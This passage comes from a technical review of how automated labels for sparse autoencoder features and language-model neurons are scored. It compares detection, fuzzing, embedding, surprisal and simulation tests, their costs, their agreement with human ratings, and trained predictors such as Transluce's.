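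The tests take much less compute than simulation, so Paulo and colleagues could use more passages per feature and try several models for both writing labels and making predictions. Unlike O'Neill and colleagues, they found that a weaker model lowered the scores by the same amount in either role.

### Why yes or no may be enough

Paulo and colleagues argue that a label should work as a binary classifier that separates the texts on which a feature fires from the rest, because SAE features are inactive almost all the time. A predictor that identifies when a feature fires, but not how strongly, can output the feature's average non-zero activation at those points and 0 everywhere else. This should account for most of the variance.

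How much it accounts for depends on how widely the non-zero activations vary. Suppose a feature fires on a share $\pi$ of tokens, and its activations on those tokens have mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$. If the predictor is always right about when the feature fires, the correlation between its predictions and the true activations is

$$r = \sqrt{\frac{(1-\pi)\,\mu^2}{(1-\pi)\,\mu^2 + \sigma^2}}$$

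For a rare feature, $\pi$ is close to 0 and has little effect on the correlation, which is 0.89 if $\sigma$ is half of $\mu$ and 0.71 if the two are equal. Llama 3.1 70B had a median simulation score of only 0.29 on Delphi's labels, so a predictor could improve a great deal just by being right about when features fire.

Predicting strengths from labels has also proved very difficult. In a follow-up experiment, EleutherAI had the smaller Llama 3.1 8B rate, from 0 to 9, how strongly a feature fires on the last token of a text, and tested only features that were firing. The ratings had a correlation of 0.16 to 0.21 with the true activations.

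A yes-or-no test ignores how strongly a feature fires, though strength does carry some meaning. *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* gave Llama 3.1 70B five passages on which the same feature fires, four with activations from one tenth of the feature's range and one from another, and asked it to find the odd one out. When the four were from the strongest tenth and the other was from the weakest, Llama succeeded 51 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent for guessing. If features had a single meaning and were simply on or off, the five passages would be indistinguishable.

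### Detection and fuzzing

For detection, Delphi collects 100 passages on which the feature fires and 100 on which it doesn't. The firing passages include ten from each tenth of the feature's activation range, so weak activations count as much as strong ones. The predictor receives the label and five shuffled passages at a time, and returns 1 for each passage on which it predicts the feature fires and 0 for each of the others. The score is the share of correct answers, and a random label gets about 0.5.

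The prompt also contains worked examples, and one of them shows that it is hard to say exactly where a label stops applying, even in a made-up case. The label is about American football positions, "specifically the tight end position". The correct answer is 1 for a passage about the tight end Rob Gronkowski and 0 for one about month names in *The Lord of the Rings*. It is also 1 for a passage that mentions a tackle and a guard, but 0 for one about a defensive end, even though that is a football position too.

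Fuzzing uses the same format, but double angle brackets mark some tokens in each passage, and the predictor judges whether all the marked tokens fit the label. In the football example, marking "tight end" is correct, but marking "defensive" and "to the" in the passage about the defensive end is wrong because "to the" isn't a position.

The difficulty of fuzzing depends on how the wrong items are made. In the first version, from July 2024, EleutherAI took passages on which the feature fires and marked other tokens in them. The predictor therefore couldn't rely on a passage's topic, and it "utterly fails" to recognise the wrongly marked passages. EleutherAI suspected that the task was too hard. In the current version, as Chen describes it, the wrong items are passages on which the feature doesn't fire, with arbitrary tokens marked. A predictor can often reject these because nothing in them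 fits the label. Chen also found that the number and position of the marks can reveal the answer.

A label can score well on fuzzing and still fail on detection, as the label for linking verbs did, so Paulo and colleagues recommend using both.

### Embedding and surprisal

Delphi has two further tests in which the predictor doesn't write an answer. In embedding scoring, an embedding model with 400 million parameters turns the label and each passage into vectors, with the label as the search query. The cosine similarity between the label's vector and a passage's vector is the confidence that the feature fires on that passage. The score is the AUROC, which is high if the firing passages are closer to the label than the silent ones are. An embedding model with 7 billion parameters gave similar scores.

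Surprisal scoring measures whether the label makes a passage easier to predict word by word. For a passage $x$ and a label $z$, a language model calculates

$$V(x) = \log p(x \mid z) - \log p(x \mid z_0)$$

where $z_0$ is the uninformative label "Various unrelated sentences". Suppose a passage about banks has a log-probability of −60 after the label "banking and financial institutions" and −66 after the uninformative one. Then $V$ is 6. For a passage about gardening, the banking label might lower the log-probability from −70 to −71, so $V$ is −1. The score is again the AUROC, with $V$ as the confidence.

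Both tests depend on the passage as a whole and can miss a feature that responds to one small word. One feature, labelled "logical operators and conjunctions", fires on "plus" in sentences such as one about the cost of a unit "plus installation". In simulation, the predictor found the right token, and the label scored 0.73. The embedding score was only 0.43, which is below chance, because a sentence about installation costs isn't similar to a description of conjunctions.

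Some features can't be described simply by the texts on which they fire. Paulo and colleagues found one that makes the model produce words about reputation. It fires where such a word is likely to come next, which can happen in many kinds of text, and its detection score was 0.6. They therefore added a test of labels that describe a feature's effect on the model's output. Features with low fuzzing scores did slightly better on this test than features with high ones, so a low score doesn't always mean that the interpreter or the predictor performed badly.

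### What the tests cost

Paulo and colleagues estimated the cost of scoring 100,000 features on 100 passages each, with either Llama 3.1 70B or Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the predictor.

| Test | Input tokens per feature | Output tokens per feature | Cost with Llama 70B | Cost with Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | 17,000 | 240 | $588 | $5,500 |
| Fuzzing | 19,600 | 249 | $676 | $6,200 |
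| Simulation, one request per passage | 104,900 | 5 | $3,600 | $31,500 |
| Simulation, token by token | 496,900 | 46,700 | $18,700 | $219,100 |

Embedding scoring would cost about $50. With Llama, detection costs about a sixth as much as simulation using the shortcut that Bills and colleagues devised. The shortcut doesn't work with the leading closed models, so a researcher who can't run a model locally has to simulate token by token, which costs over 30 times as much as detection.

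Even this understates the difference in cost, because Claude is better than Llama at simulation but not at detection. Paulo and colleagues therefore suggest comparing detection on Llama with simulation on Claude. Detection then costs $588, compared with $219,100 for simulation if it has to be done token by token.

About 70 percent of the input tokens in detection are instructions and worked examples that are the same in every request, so the real cost may be lower with providers that charge less for repeated text. Detection and fuzzing are also faster than simulation. In the 2024 version of its paper, EleutherAI ran Llama 3 70B on a single graphics card and needed about 4 seconds to evaluate five passages with either method, compared with 74 seconds with simulation.

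### Claude and Llama in both roles

Paulo and colleagues varied the interpreter while keeping Llama 70B as the predictor, then varied the predictor while keeping Llama 70B's labels. The features come from a 131,000-feature SAE trained on Gemma 2 9b. The table gives median scores from both experiments.

| Interpreter | Predictor | Fuzzing | Detection | Simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B | Llama 70B | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.29 |
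| Llama 70B | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.76 | 0.72 | 0.33 |
| Llama 70B | Llama 8B | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.26 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Llama 70B | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.30 |
| Llama 8B | Llama 70B | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.26 |
| Human | Llama 70B | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.36 |
| Random label | Llama 70B | 0.51 | 0.51 | −0.02 |

Replacing Llama 70B with Llama 8B lowers the fuzzing score by 0.06, detection by 0.04 and simulation by 0.03, whether the smaller model writes the labels or makes the predictions. For these two models, then, labelling is as demanding as prediction. O'Neill and colleagues' two interpreters tied when the weaker GPT-3.5 was the predictor, but Llama 70B's labels score higher than Llama 8B's when the stronger Llama 70B is the predictor. Paulo and colleagues didn't test Llama 8B in both roles at once, which would have shown whether Llama 70B's labels also raise scores when Llama 8B is the predictor.

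Replacing Llama 70B with Claude raises the simulation score by 0.04 when Claude is the predictor, but by only 0.01 when it is the interpreter. This fits the suggestion that prediction is harder than interpretation, but only for simulation. In fuzzing and detection, Claude is no better than Llama 70B in either role. The spread of detection scores is also similar, with the middle half of the features scoring between 0.58 and 0.87 when Claude is the predictor and between 0.63 and 0.85 when Llama 70B is. Apparently, Llama 70B is capable enough for the yes-or-no questions, and a more capable model helps only with the harder task of locating and grading activations.

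The human labels suggest that labels could still be improved, even though Claude had only a small advantage as an interpreter. With Llama as the predictor, human labels raised the simulation score by 0.07, more than using Claude as the predictor did. Llama could evidently make use of better labels than Claude wrote. Paulo and colleagues point out that they hadn't adapted the interpreter's prompt to Claude. The simulation scores and the human labels cover only 100 features, and the human labels were no better than Llama's for fuzzing or detection.

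The choice of what to label affected the scores more than any of these replacements did. Paulo and colleagues also labelled the neurons of Gemma 2 9b instead of SAE features, counting only the 32 most active neurons on each token. The median score was 0.62 for fuzzing and 0.59 for detection.

### Agreement between the tests and with people

Paulo and colleagues scored 800 labels with all five methods to find out whether the tests that need less compute give high scores to the same labels as simulation does. They also had people rate how well 81 labels fitted texts, from 1 ("Explanation not related to the text") to 4 ("Explanation describes the activation of the tokens"). The table gives rank correlations.

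| Test | Correlation with simulation | Correlation with human ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Fuzzing | 0.75 | 0.69 |
| Detection | 0.44 | 0.59 |
| Embedding | 0.28 | 0.32 |
| Surprisal | 0.15 | 0.34 |
| Simulation | – | 0.60 |

Fuzzing is closest to simulation, as we would expect if a simulation score depends mainly on identifying the tokens with non-zero activations. It also agrees with human ratings slightly better than simulation does, and costs much less. But human ratings of this kind don't penalise labels that are too broad.

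Some of the disagreement comes from Llama's simulation errors. Paulo and colleagues repeated the simulations with Claude on 100 features and compared the results with the same scores from the other tests. The correlation between simulation and fuzzing rose from 0.69 to 0.75, and between simulation and detection from 0.31 to 0.38. Most of the gap between simulation and detection remained because a passage can contain the right concept while the feature fires on only one of its words.

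### Labels that fail on weak activations

Paulo and colleagues also tested how the choice of passages affects the label. They gave the interpreter either the 40 passages with the highest activations or 40 sampled evenly from all activation strengths. The median fuzzing score was 0.73 for labels based on the top passages and 0.77 for labels based on the even sample. The median detection scores were 0.72 and 0.74.

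The medians differ only slightly because two effects partly offset each other. Labels based on top passages are narrower, so the predictor makes fewer false alarms with them but misses more firings, especially weak ones. A test that used only strong activations would make these labels look better than they are.

An interpreter can write a poor label from a feature's top passages alone or from a set that includes weaker ones. The top passages of one feature are about buffers, meaning things that separate or protect, and the interpreter's label described that. Across its full activation range, the feature also fires on "buff", "buffs" and "Buffy", as in the television series, and a label that included these scored much higher. Another feature fires most strongly on descriptions of food and leftovers, but its weaker passages led the interpreter to write a vague label about prepositions, articles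 and words for possession or quantity.

| Feature | Passages used for the label | Fuzzing | Detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buffers | Top | 0.80 | 0.74 |
| Buffers | Whole range | 0.95 | 0.93 |
| Food | Top | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| Food | Whole range | 0.57 | 0.54 |

For each feature, both rows used the same interpreter and predictor, and only the passages changed. The detection score changed by 0.19 for one feature and 0.35 for the other, far more than the difference between the median scores for Llama 8B and Llama 70B. GPT-4o based O'Neill and colleagues' labels on only the top five abstracts, so some of them probably had the same fault as the narrow label for buffers. A stronger predictor could not have corrected that fault.

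Weak activations are hard to predict even with broader labels. EleutherAI reports that its labels separated firing from silent passages with a balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies on firing and silent passages) of 76 percent overall, but accuracy could fall below 40 percent for weaker activations. Some weak activations are still interpretable, though. When judges in *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* looked for the one passage on which a feature was silent, their accuracy on the most interpretable features stayed above 75 percent even for weak activations.

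Delphi's results may also help explain why O'Neill and colleagues' larger SAEs scored lower. In those SAEs, the total number of features and the number that fire on each abstract rose together. In Delphi, an SAE with 131,000 features scored higher on fuzzing than one with 16,000 (0.76 against 0.73), with a similar number of features firing on each token. *SAEBench* also reports that scores generally rise with the total number of features, and that SAEs with fewer active features per token tend to be easier to interpret. The decline on scientific abstracts therefore probably came from counting more weak activations as firing rather than from having more features, although SAEs trained on whole abstracts may behave differently.

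### The same predictor on balanced and natural texts

Delphi's even mix of firing and silent passages is convenient for comparing labels, but it conceals how many false alarms a predictor would produce on ordinary text. If a feature fires on a share $\pi$ of texts, and the predictor has a recall of $R$ and a false-alarm rate of $f$, then

$$F_1 = \frac{2\pi R}{\pi R + (1-\pi) f + \pi}$$

Suppose a predictor says yes to 90 percent of the texts on which a feature fires and wrongly says yes to 5 percent of the texts on which it doesn't. On 100 texts of each kind, it has 90 correct detections, 10 misses and 5 false alarms, so F1 is 180/195, or 0.92. If the feature fires on only one text in 1,000, a sample of 100,000 texts has 100 on which it fires. The predictor still finds 90 of them and misses 10, but it also has 4,995 false alarms, so F1 is 180/5,185, or about 0.03.

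| Share of texts that make the feature fire | Precision | F1 | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.925 |
| 10% | 0.67 | 0.77 | 0.925 |
| 1% | 0.15 | 0.26 | 0.925 |
| 0.1% | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.925 |

Every row uses the same predictor. To reach an F1 of 0.9 on the rarest feature with the same recall, the predictor would have to lower its false-alarm rate from 1 in 20 to about 1 in 10,000.

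Like the smaller tests on neurons and abstracts, a balanced test with 100 silent passages tends to miss labels that are too broad. If a feature fires on one passage in 1,000 and its label fits two in 1,000, there is a 90 percent chance that none of the 100 silent passages fits the label.

When Oikarinen and colleagues doubled the number of inputs to which a correct label applied, balanced accuracy fell noticeably for only 54 percent of the units. In simulations, nearly all the measures detected the change for units that fire on more than 10 percent of inputs, and the failures occurred with units that fire less often.

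*Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes a labelling error that random samples may not expose. Suppose a feature fires on "Tom" only after "Hello", and the texts contain "Tom" only in that position. The interpreter will probably write a label that omits "Hello", and the label will still get a perfect score. The paper recommends choosing silent texts that are harder to tell apart from firing ones, or having a model write such texts. Paulo and colleagues suggest using passages on which similar features fire. Delisle and Tan's scores fell when they used such passages.

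### SAEBench's fourteen passages

*SAEBench* uses a form of detection to compare whole SAEs, testing 1,000 features from each. GPT-4o-mini labels each feature from passages with the firing tokens marked. It then receives its own label and 14 shuffled, unmarked passages, and predicts which passages make the feature fire. Ten of the passages are random, two have the feature's highest activations, and two come from a sample that favours higher activations.

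The benchmark scores a feature by the accuracy of these predictions. If this means plain accuracy, and the feature fires on none of the random passages, then always answering no is correct for 10 of the 14 passages and scores 71 percent. This doesn't require a useful label or a capable predictor. The table gives some other patterns of answers.

| Predictor's answers | Accuracy | F1 |
|---|---|---|
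| No to everything | 71% | 0 |
| Finds only the two strongest passages | 86% | 0.67 |
| Finds all four, with one false alarm | 93% | 0.89 |
| All correct | 100% | 1 |
| Yes to everything | 29% | 0.44 |

A predictor that scores 86 percent here has missed half of the firing passages. Always answering no scores only 29 percentage points below a perfect score, so even large differences in recall become small differences in accuracy. This may be one reason why automated interpretability scores often fail to distinguish between types of SAE, as *SAEBench* notes. Accuracy failed both of Oikarinen and colleagues' tests, one for labels that are too narrow and one for labels that are too broad, because it depends mostly on the many inputs that neither fit the label nor activate the unit.

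Delphi's balanced accuracy avoids the high baseline, since always answering no scores 50 percent. *SAEBench* could do the same by averaging the accuracy on firing passages with the accuracy on silent ones. With only four firing passages, though, missing one would still lower a feature's balanced accuracy by 12.5 points.

### Predicting which of 131,000 features are active

If labels described features completely, a language model could read them and predict every activation, and its predictions could replace the SAE's encoder. EleutherAI tried this on one layer of Gemma 2 9b in preliminary experiments. The replacement almost completely destroyed Gemma's performance, so EleutherAI examined the parts of the task separately.

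The SAE has 131,000 features, of which about 50 are active on any one token. EleutherAI gave Llama 3.1 8B a 32-token text and a feature's label, and the model predicted whether the feature was active on the last token. For each text, EleutherAI tested all the active features and 1,000 random inactive ones.

With labels based on passages of all activation strengths, Llama found 42 percent of the active features and correctly rejected about 90 percent of the inactive ones. For a text with 50 active features, that is 21 correct detections, 29 misses and 100 false alarms, which gives an F1 of 0.25, close to the reported average of 0.24. At the same error rates, testing all 131,000 features would have produced about 13,000 false alarms and an F1 of 0.003.

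Even if EleutherAI had counted only predictions with over 99.9 percent confidence, about 170 features would have been predicted active on each token, and these rarely included any that really were. EleutherAI estimates that a usable predictor would have to reject at least 99.9 percent of the inactive features. Missing some active features does less harm, because the strongest ones matter most. With only the top fifth of the active features, Gemma's output was not much further from the original than with all of them.

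EleutherAI tried several ways to improve the predictions.

| Predictor | Passages used for the labels | Share of active features found | F1 | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B | Top | 0.34 | 0.24 | 0.80 |
| Llama 8B | All strengths | 0.42 | 0.24 | 0.82 |
| Llama 70B | All strengths | 0.44 | 0.27 | 0.84 |
| Llama 8B, given the label's detection score | All strengths | 0.57 | 0.28 | 0.84 |
| Llama 8B, given the label's fuzzing score | All strengths | 0.58 | 0.28 | 0.84 |
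| Llama 8B, fine-tuned | Top | 0.28 | 0.23 | 0.82 |

Replacing the 8B Llama predictor with the 70B model improved results only slightly. With broader labels, the predictor found more of the active features, but F1 stayed the same, so false alarms must also have increased. The best results came from adding the label's fuzzing or detection score to the prompt. A label can sound precise and still be wrong, and the score indicates how reliable it is. The 8B model with the score did slightly better than the 70B model without it. In this test, then, predictions were weak partly because the prompt lacked information about label quality.

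EleutherAI also fine-tuned Llama 8B on examples of the task. The model became much better at rejecting inactive features, but it found fewer of the active ones, 28 percent compared with 34 percent before fine-tuning with the same kind of label. EleutherAI attributes this partly to the large majority of inactive features in the training examples, and thinks a different mixture might give better results.

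## Training a model to predict activations

EleutherAI gained little from training a model to make yes-or-no predictions, but training has worked much better for predicting activation strength. In *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description*, Choi, Huang and colleagues (2024) trained an 8-billion-parameter model to simulate activations from labels, and it scored far higher than a prompted 70-billion-parameter model.

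For the study, the research organisation Transluce used neurons from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, the chat version of Meta's model, rather than SAE features. Choi and colleagues write that their method would also work for SAE features. They chose neurons because they found good neuron labels useful for tracing a model's behaviour, and because using neurons avoids the computation needed to train an SAE. Neurons often respond to unrelated things, and this remained a problem. Some neurons with labels about the Bible, for example, were active on texts that had nothing to do with it.

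These neurons can activate negatively as well as positively, and the two directions often have different meanings. For example, one neuron activates most positively on texts about the eastern Sierra and the east coast, and most negatively on texts about Portland and Puget Sound, in the Pacific Northwest. Choi and colleagues therefore wrote two labels for each neuron, which is easier than finding one label for both directions.

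### Why prompting was too slow

Llama 3.1 8B has 458,752 neurons, and Choi and colleagues wanted to test 25 labels for each direction of each neuron, using 25 texts per label. This takes about 573 million predictions, each covering a whole text.

OpenAI's prompted simulation was too slow for this, even with the single-request shortcut. A model needs to be large to do the task from instructions alone. The prompt is also long, because it contains worked examples and adds a tab and a placeholder to every token of the text.

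Choi and colleagues instead trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct to predict activations. The model receives only a neuron's label and a text. At each token, it predicts the neuron's activation as a whole number from 0 to 10, rather than predicting the next token. Like the neuron, it has access only to the text up to that point.

Scoring all the labels took 2,891 GPU hours and cost $5,174, or about $9 per million texts. Paulo and colleagues' estimate for simulation with a prompted Llama 70B, using the shortcut, works out to about $360 per million texts, each a third as long. The comparison is rough because the first figure is the cost of renting GPUs and the second is based on a provider's price per token. Writing the labels with GPT-4o-mini cost $15,951, about three times as much as scoring them.

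### Two rounds of training

A predictor has to learn which activations follow from an accurate label, so its training examples should contain accurate labels. Having people write thousands of them would be expensive. GPT-4o-mini can write labels cheaply, but their accuracy varies. It wrote five labels for a neuron that responds to word fragments such as "stab", "LAB" and "CAB". The label that listed these fragments scored 0.86, one about capital letters scored 0.28, and the other three, including one about stability and reliability, scored below 0.1. If most training labels were like those three, the predictor would learn to rely little on the labels.

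Choi and colleagues therefore trained two predictors in turn. The first learned from randomly chosen labels, some good and some bad, and was accurate enough to rank the labels of new neurons. The second learned from the top-ranked labels.

| | First predictor | Second predictor |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 2,109 | 2,000 new ones |
| Label paired with a text | Random choice from the neuron's labels | Label ranked best by the first predictor |
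| Texts for each direction of a neuron | 25 | 5 |
| Training steps × examples per step | 1,500 × 64 | 650 × 32 |

The first predictor thus trained on about 96,000 examples and the second on about 21,000. The first set includes 109 neurons that Choi and colleagues added because at least one of their labels mentions a formatting marker, such as the one that opens a chat message. The predictor initially couldn't score these labels because it treated a marker mentioned in a label as an actual marker. Choi and colleagues fixed this by adding four tokens to its vocabulary to stand for the markers.

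### Choosing the best of many labels

A fast predictor makes it practical to write many labels and keep the one with the highest score, a method known as best-of-*k* sampling. For each label, the interpreter receives 10 to 20 of the texts that activate the neuron most, with double braces around the most active tokens. The texts and the worked example vary between requests so that the labels differ. The predictor then scores each label on 20 top-activating texts and five random ones, none of which the interpreter received.

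The average score of the best label rises with *k* according to a power law that levels off, which has the form

$$\bar{r}(k) = a - b\,k^{-c}$$

where $a$ is the ceiling and $b$ and $c$ set how fast the score approaches it. Choi and colleagues fitted the curve to values of *k* up to 25, and it correctly predicted the scores for 26 to 50. The first few extra labels help most. If $c$ were 0.5, for instance, halving the remaining distance to the ceiling would always take four times as many labels.

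Choi and colleagues also trained the interpreter, so that it would need fewer attempts to write a good label. GPT-4o-mini wrote 50 labels for each direction of 2,000 neurons, and they trained it to write the best one directly. With 50 attempts, the trained version scored as well as the original would with about 150. They then trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct as an interpreter on the trained version's best-of-25 labels for 8,000 neurons. Llama scored slightly higher than the trained GPT-4o-mini, but their published labels come from GPT-4o-mini because they could produce labels faster with it.

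Choi and colleagues also tested changes to the interpreter's prompt. Labels scored lower when the prompt listed each token with its activation, as OpenAI's did, than when it highlighted the active tokens. This held for both the trained predictor and a prompted one, and agrees with Lee and colleagues' finding that GPT-3.5 wrote better labels from a simpler format. Adding more worked examples also lowered the score, as did having the interpreter reason step by step. Choi and colleagues suspect that both changes make the labels less varied, which would leave fewer distinct labels to choose from. But extra examples lowered the score even with a single label, where variety can't matter.

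### The same labels with a trained and a prompted predictor

For comparison, a human expert labelled 100 random neurons using the same texts. The expert was one of the researchers, chosen because their labels had scored higher than those of three others in a trial. The expert could check each label's score and revise the label, and wrote about three labels per neuron in 3.6 minutes. Choi and colleagues then scored each neuron's best human label and the best of its 25 automated labels on new texts.

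They did this with their trained predictor and with Llama 3.1 70B Instruct, which they prompted the way OpenAI had prompted GPT-4. The table gives the average correlations.

| Labels | Prompted Llama 70B | Trained Llama 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 0.34 | 0.55 |
| Automated | 0.38 | 0.61 |

These are all four combinations of two sets of labels and two predictors. O'Neill and colleagues don't report them in their text. Replacing the predictor raises the correlation by 0.21 or 0.23, and replacing the labels raises it by 0.04 or 0.06. This strongly supports the idea that the predictor limits the score, at least for neurons. Many of the errors in prompted simulation evidently occurred because the model was poor at the task, not because the labels lacked the necessary information.

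Both sets of labels were already good, since each was the best of several attempts. The comparison therefore doesn't measure how much a bad label lowers the score. For the neuron that responds to word fragments, the choice among five labels changed the score by 0.85. Choi and colleagues also didn't try to improve the prompt for the 70B model, so a better prompt might narrow the gap.

Training can also raise scores without making a predictor better at using labels, because the predictor may learn where activations usually occur. Chen tested this by training a small text encoder (22.7 million parameters) with and without labels on 360 SAE features from GPT-2 small. The labels and texts came from Neuronpedia, a website that collects features and their labels. On 100 other features, the predictions of the encoder trained with labels had an average correlation of 0.526 with the true activations.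 The encoder trained without labels reached 0.438, or 83 percent of that. Most of these texts are 17 tokens long and have the strongest activation in the middle, so a model can do well by learning the position.

The encoder trained with labels used them, since its score fell by more than two-thirds when Chen gave it labels from other features. But it also depended on the layout of the texts. On longer excerpts, cut so that the strongest activation could be anywhere, its correlation was only 0.193. A prompted Llama 3.1 8B, about 350 times larger, reached almost the same correlation, 0.194.

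Choi and colleagues cut their web texts at random, so their predictor couldn't rely on the same regularity. It may have learned others, such as which kinds of token tend to activate neurons. Choi and colleagues don't report a test with shuffled or missing labels, so part of the gain over the prompted model may not come from the labels. This wouldn't affect the choice among a neuron's 25 labels, because what the predictor can infer from the text alone is the same for all of them, and only the labels can make their scores differ.

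### Choosing labels by the score they are judged on

Best-of-*k* sampling makes the score partly circular. If the predictor chooses a label, that label will tend to suit the predictor, and a high score from the same predictor is then weaker evidence that the label is accurate. We can write a label's measured score as

$$r = q + b + \varepsilon$$

where $q$ is the score that an accurate label of this quality deserves, $b$ is the predictor's bias for or against the wording, and $\varepsilon$ is luck from the choice of test texts. Picking the highest of 25 scores favours labels with a high $b$ and $\varepsilon$ as well as those with a high $q$. Suppose that all 25 labels are equally good and their scores differ only by luck, with a standard deviation of 0.02. The best one will then appear about 0.04 better than it is.

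Scoring the chosen label on new texts removes the effect of luck in choosing it. Choi and colleagues divided their texts into three equal parts, one for writing labels, one for choosing among them and one for the final comparison with the human expert. In a check on 100 neurons, scores were 0.04 lower on average on the final part than on the part used for choosing. The scores for the full set of neurons come from the part used for choosing, because testing even one label per neuron again would have taken 116 hours of processor time. These scores are therefore slightly too high, as are the scores on which the power law is based.

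Testing the labels on new texts doesn't remove the trained predictor's bias, because the same predictor still scores them. Scoring with the prompted Llama 70B helps check for this bias, because that model wasn't used to choose the labels or trained on similar ones. The automated labels scored higher than the human ones by about a tenth with either predictor. They scored higher on 75 of the 100 neurons with the trained predictor and on 65 with the prompted one. So a bias specific to the trained predictor can't explain most of the difference. But the two predictors come from the same model family and may share some biases. The human expert had also revised labels to raise the trained predictor's score, so neither set of labels was independent of it.

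Choi and colleagues didn't test whether people could predict activations from the labels. Scores for human and automated labels were correlated across neurons, so the same neurons seem to be difficult for both the predictor and the expert. They point out that this isn't enough to show that the predictor uses labels as people do. During training, it might learn associations between labels and activations that make no sense to a reader, and labels that relied on them would then score higher.

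The way Choi and colleagues trained the models could strengthen such a preference. The first predictor chose the labels that trained the second, and the second chose the labels that trained the interpreters. A tendency of the first predictor could therefore end up in the interpreters' labels without anyone intending it. The researchers suggest training a future predictor on the activations that people would expect from a label.

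Small differences in score may not matter to a reader. For a neuron that responds to reinforcement learning, a method of training AI by reward, the automated label scored 0.83 and the human-written one 0.74. Both labels name reinforcement learning and differ mainly in their examples.

Most texts in every part of the comparison were top-activating, so neither the held-out texts nor the second predictor tests how well the labels fit weak activations. Choi and colleagues sometimes found that a behaviour they wanted to explain depended on weaker activations, which their labels might not describe.

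### Later uses of trained predictors

*Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* applies the method to SAE features, using a new predictor trained on Neuronpedia's labels. Transluce has released a predictor of this kind for Llama 3.1 8B. It predicts an activation for each token and runs only with Transluce's software.

The labels that such a predictor learns from can be wrong. For example, one feature fires on phrases such as "rather than", but Neuronpedia's label describes technical terms. The new predictor's developers examined 100 cases in which an interpreter's label had nothing in common with Neuronpedia's, and attributed about 43 percent of the mismatches to poor Neuronpedia labels. These cases were selected for disagreement, so the share of poor labels overall is probably much lower.

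*ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses Choi and colleagues' trained interpreter and predictor to label groups of neurons. It studies how Llama 3.1 8B Instruct answers questions such as which city is the capital of the state containing Dallas. The predictor estimates how much each token of the question contributed to a group's activation, a task it wasn't trained for. For eight groups, the best of 20 automated labels had an average correlation of 0.774, compared with 0.779 for an expert's labels.

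Some of the selected labels contain nonsense. One begins with "mustacheardownloader" and then describes requests for city names. The nonsense may not have raised the label's score, but it evidently didn't lower it enough for a cleaner label to win.

Arora and colleagues also labelled each group's effect on the model's answer, using Claude Haiku 4.5 as both interpreter and predictor. The automated labels averaged 0.812 on this task and the human labels 0.648. The automated labels may be better, but they were also the best of 20, and they may suit Claude in particular, which was the only predictor used to score them.

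Researchers can also test a group's label without a predictor, by switching the group off and checking whether the model's answer changes as the label suggests. Arora and colleagues did this for a group with the summary label "Dallas Texas". The model's probability of answering "Austin" fell from 96.5 to 52.7 percent, and "Oklahoma" became the next most likely answer. When they switched off a second group, labelled "capital city first token", the model answered "Texas" instead of naming the capital. Switching off most of the other groups had little effect, so this test could confirm only a few labels.

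Other researchers have used the neuron labels without scoring them again. *Frame-Conditioned Moral Computation in LLaMA 3.1-8B-Instruct* (2026), an audit of the model's ethical reasoning, relies on Transluce's labels to interpret the active neurons. GPT-4o-mini shortens the labels, and an automatic procedure then groups neurons whose shortened labels have similar meanings. An inaccurate label can therefore put a neuron in the wrong group and affect the audit's conclusions about the model.

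Trained predictors are also less flexible than prompted ones. Choi and colleagues' predictor divides text into the same tokens as Llama 3.1, so that each prediction belongs to one of the subject model's tokens. When Arora and colleagues repeated their analysis on Qwen3 32B, which divides text differently, they had no trained interpreter or predictor for it, so they prompted Claude Haiku 4.5 instead.

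## Putting more effort into the label

Choi and colleagues raised simulation scores by more than 0.2 when they replaced the predictor but kept the labels. If prediction is the bottleneck, the complementary test of improving the labels with the same predictor should raise scores only a little.

Since 2025, researchers have tried to improve labels in two main ways. Some use an agent, a language model that can run experiments on a feature and revise its label based on the results. Others train an interpreter to label a feature from its direction inside the subject model instead of from example texts.

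### An agent, Delphi and human experts

Parkhamchuk and Payne describe one such agent in a 2026 post on LessWrong, a forum popular with AI safety researchers. They first checked Delphi's labels for 50 features of an SAE trained on Gemma 2 2B and judged 19 of them unsatisfactory. Seven were too broad or too narrow, three were unclear or too long, and two were wrong. One of the wrong labels was about "short substrings", but the feature fires on tokens ending in "u". The other seven described the texts on which the feature fires, when its effect on the model's next words would have been a better description.

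The agent runs on Claude Haiku 4.5 and has tools to address each of these faults. It can look at passages from the whole activation range, and it can write texts that should or shouldn't activate the feature and measure the result. It can steer the model by amplifying the feature while the model generates text. It can also score a draft label and revise it. Labelling one feature costs between $0.39 and $1.70.

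Interpretability researchers also labelled the features by hand, using Neuronpedia to test prompts and steer the model. They aimed for short labels that set clear limits, covered most of a feature's activations, including weak ones, and mentioned any effect the feature had on the model's output. Haiku wrote Delphi's labels too and was the predictor for all three sets of labels. The table gives average scores for 27 features, in percent.

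| Labels | Detection | Fuzzing | Embedding | Average | Features on which they scored best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delphi | 85.1 | 78.8 | 87.5 | 83.8 | 13 |
| Agent | 80.9 | 76.5 | 87.5 | 81.6 | 13 |
| Experts | 58.0 | 58.9 | 85.9 | 67.6 | 1 |

The agent's extra work did not help, even though it could check its drafts with the same kind of scoring. The experts did much worse than either automated method. In their summary, Parkhamchuk and Payne compare 58 percent for the experts with 82 and 84 percent for the other two, but the 58 percent is for detection alone. The gap between the averages is smaller, at 14 to 16 points.

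### Why the experts scored lowest

Parkhamchuk and Payne suspect that the features themselves limit how high the scores can go, because some mix several meanings. They grouped the features by the share of total activation that falls on the most common token.

| Share on the most common token | Features | Experts | Agent | Delphi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least 0.5 | 5 | 70.0 | 91.6 | 89.5 |
| 0.2 to 0.5 | 12 | 70.2 | 83.1 | 87.2 |
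| 0.1 to 0.2 | 5 | 67.0 | 75.6 | 77.6 |
| Below 0.1 | 5 | 59.5 | 74.2 | 76.2 |

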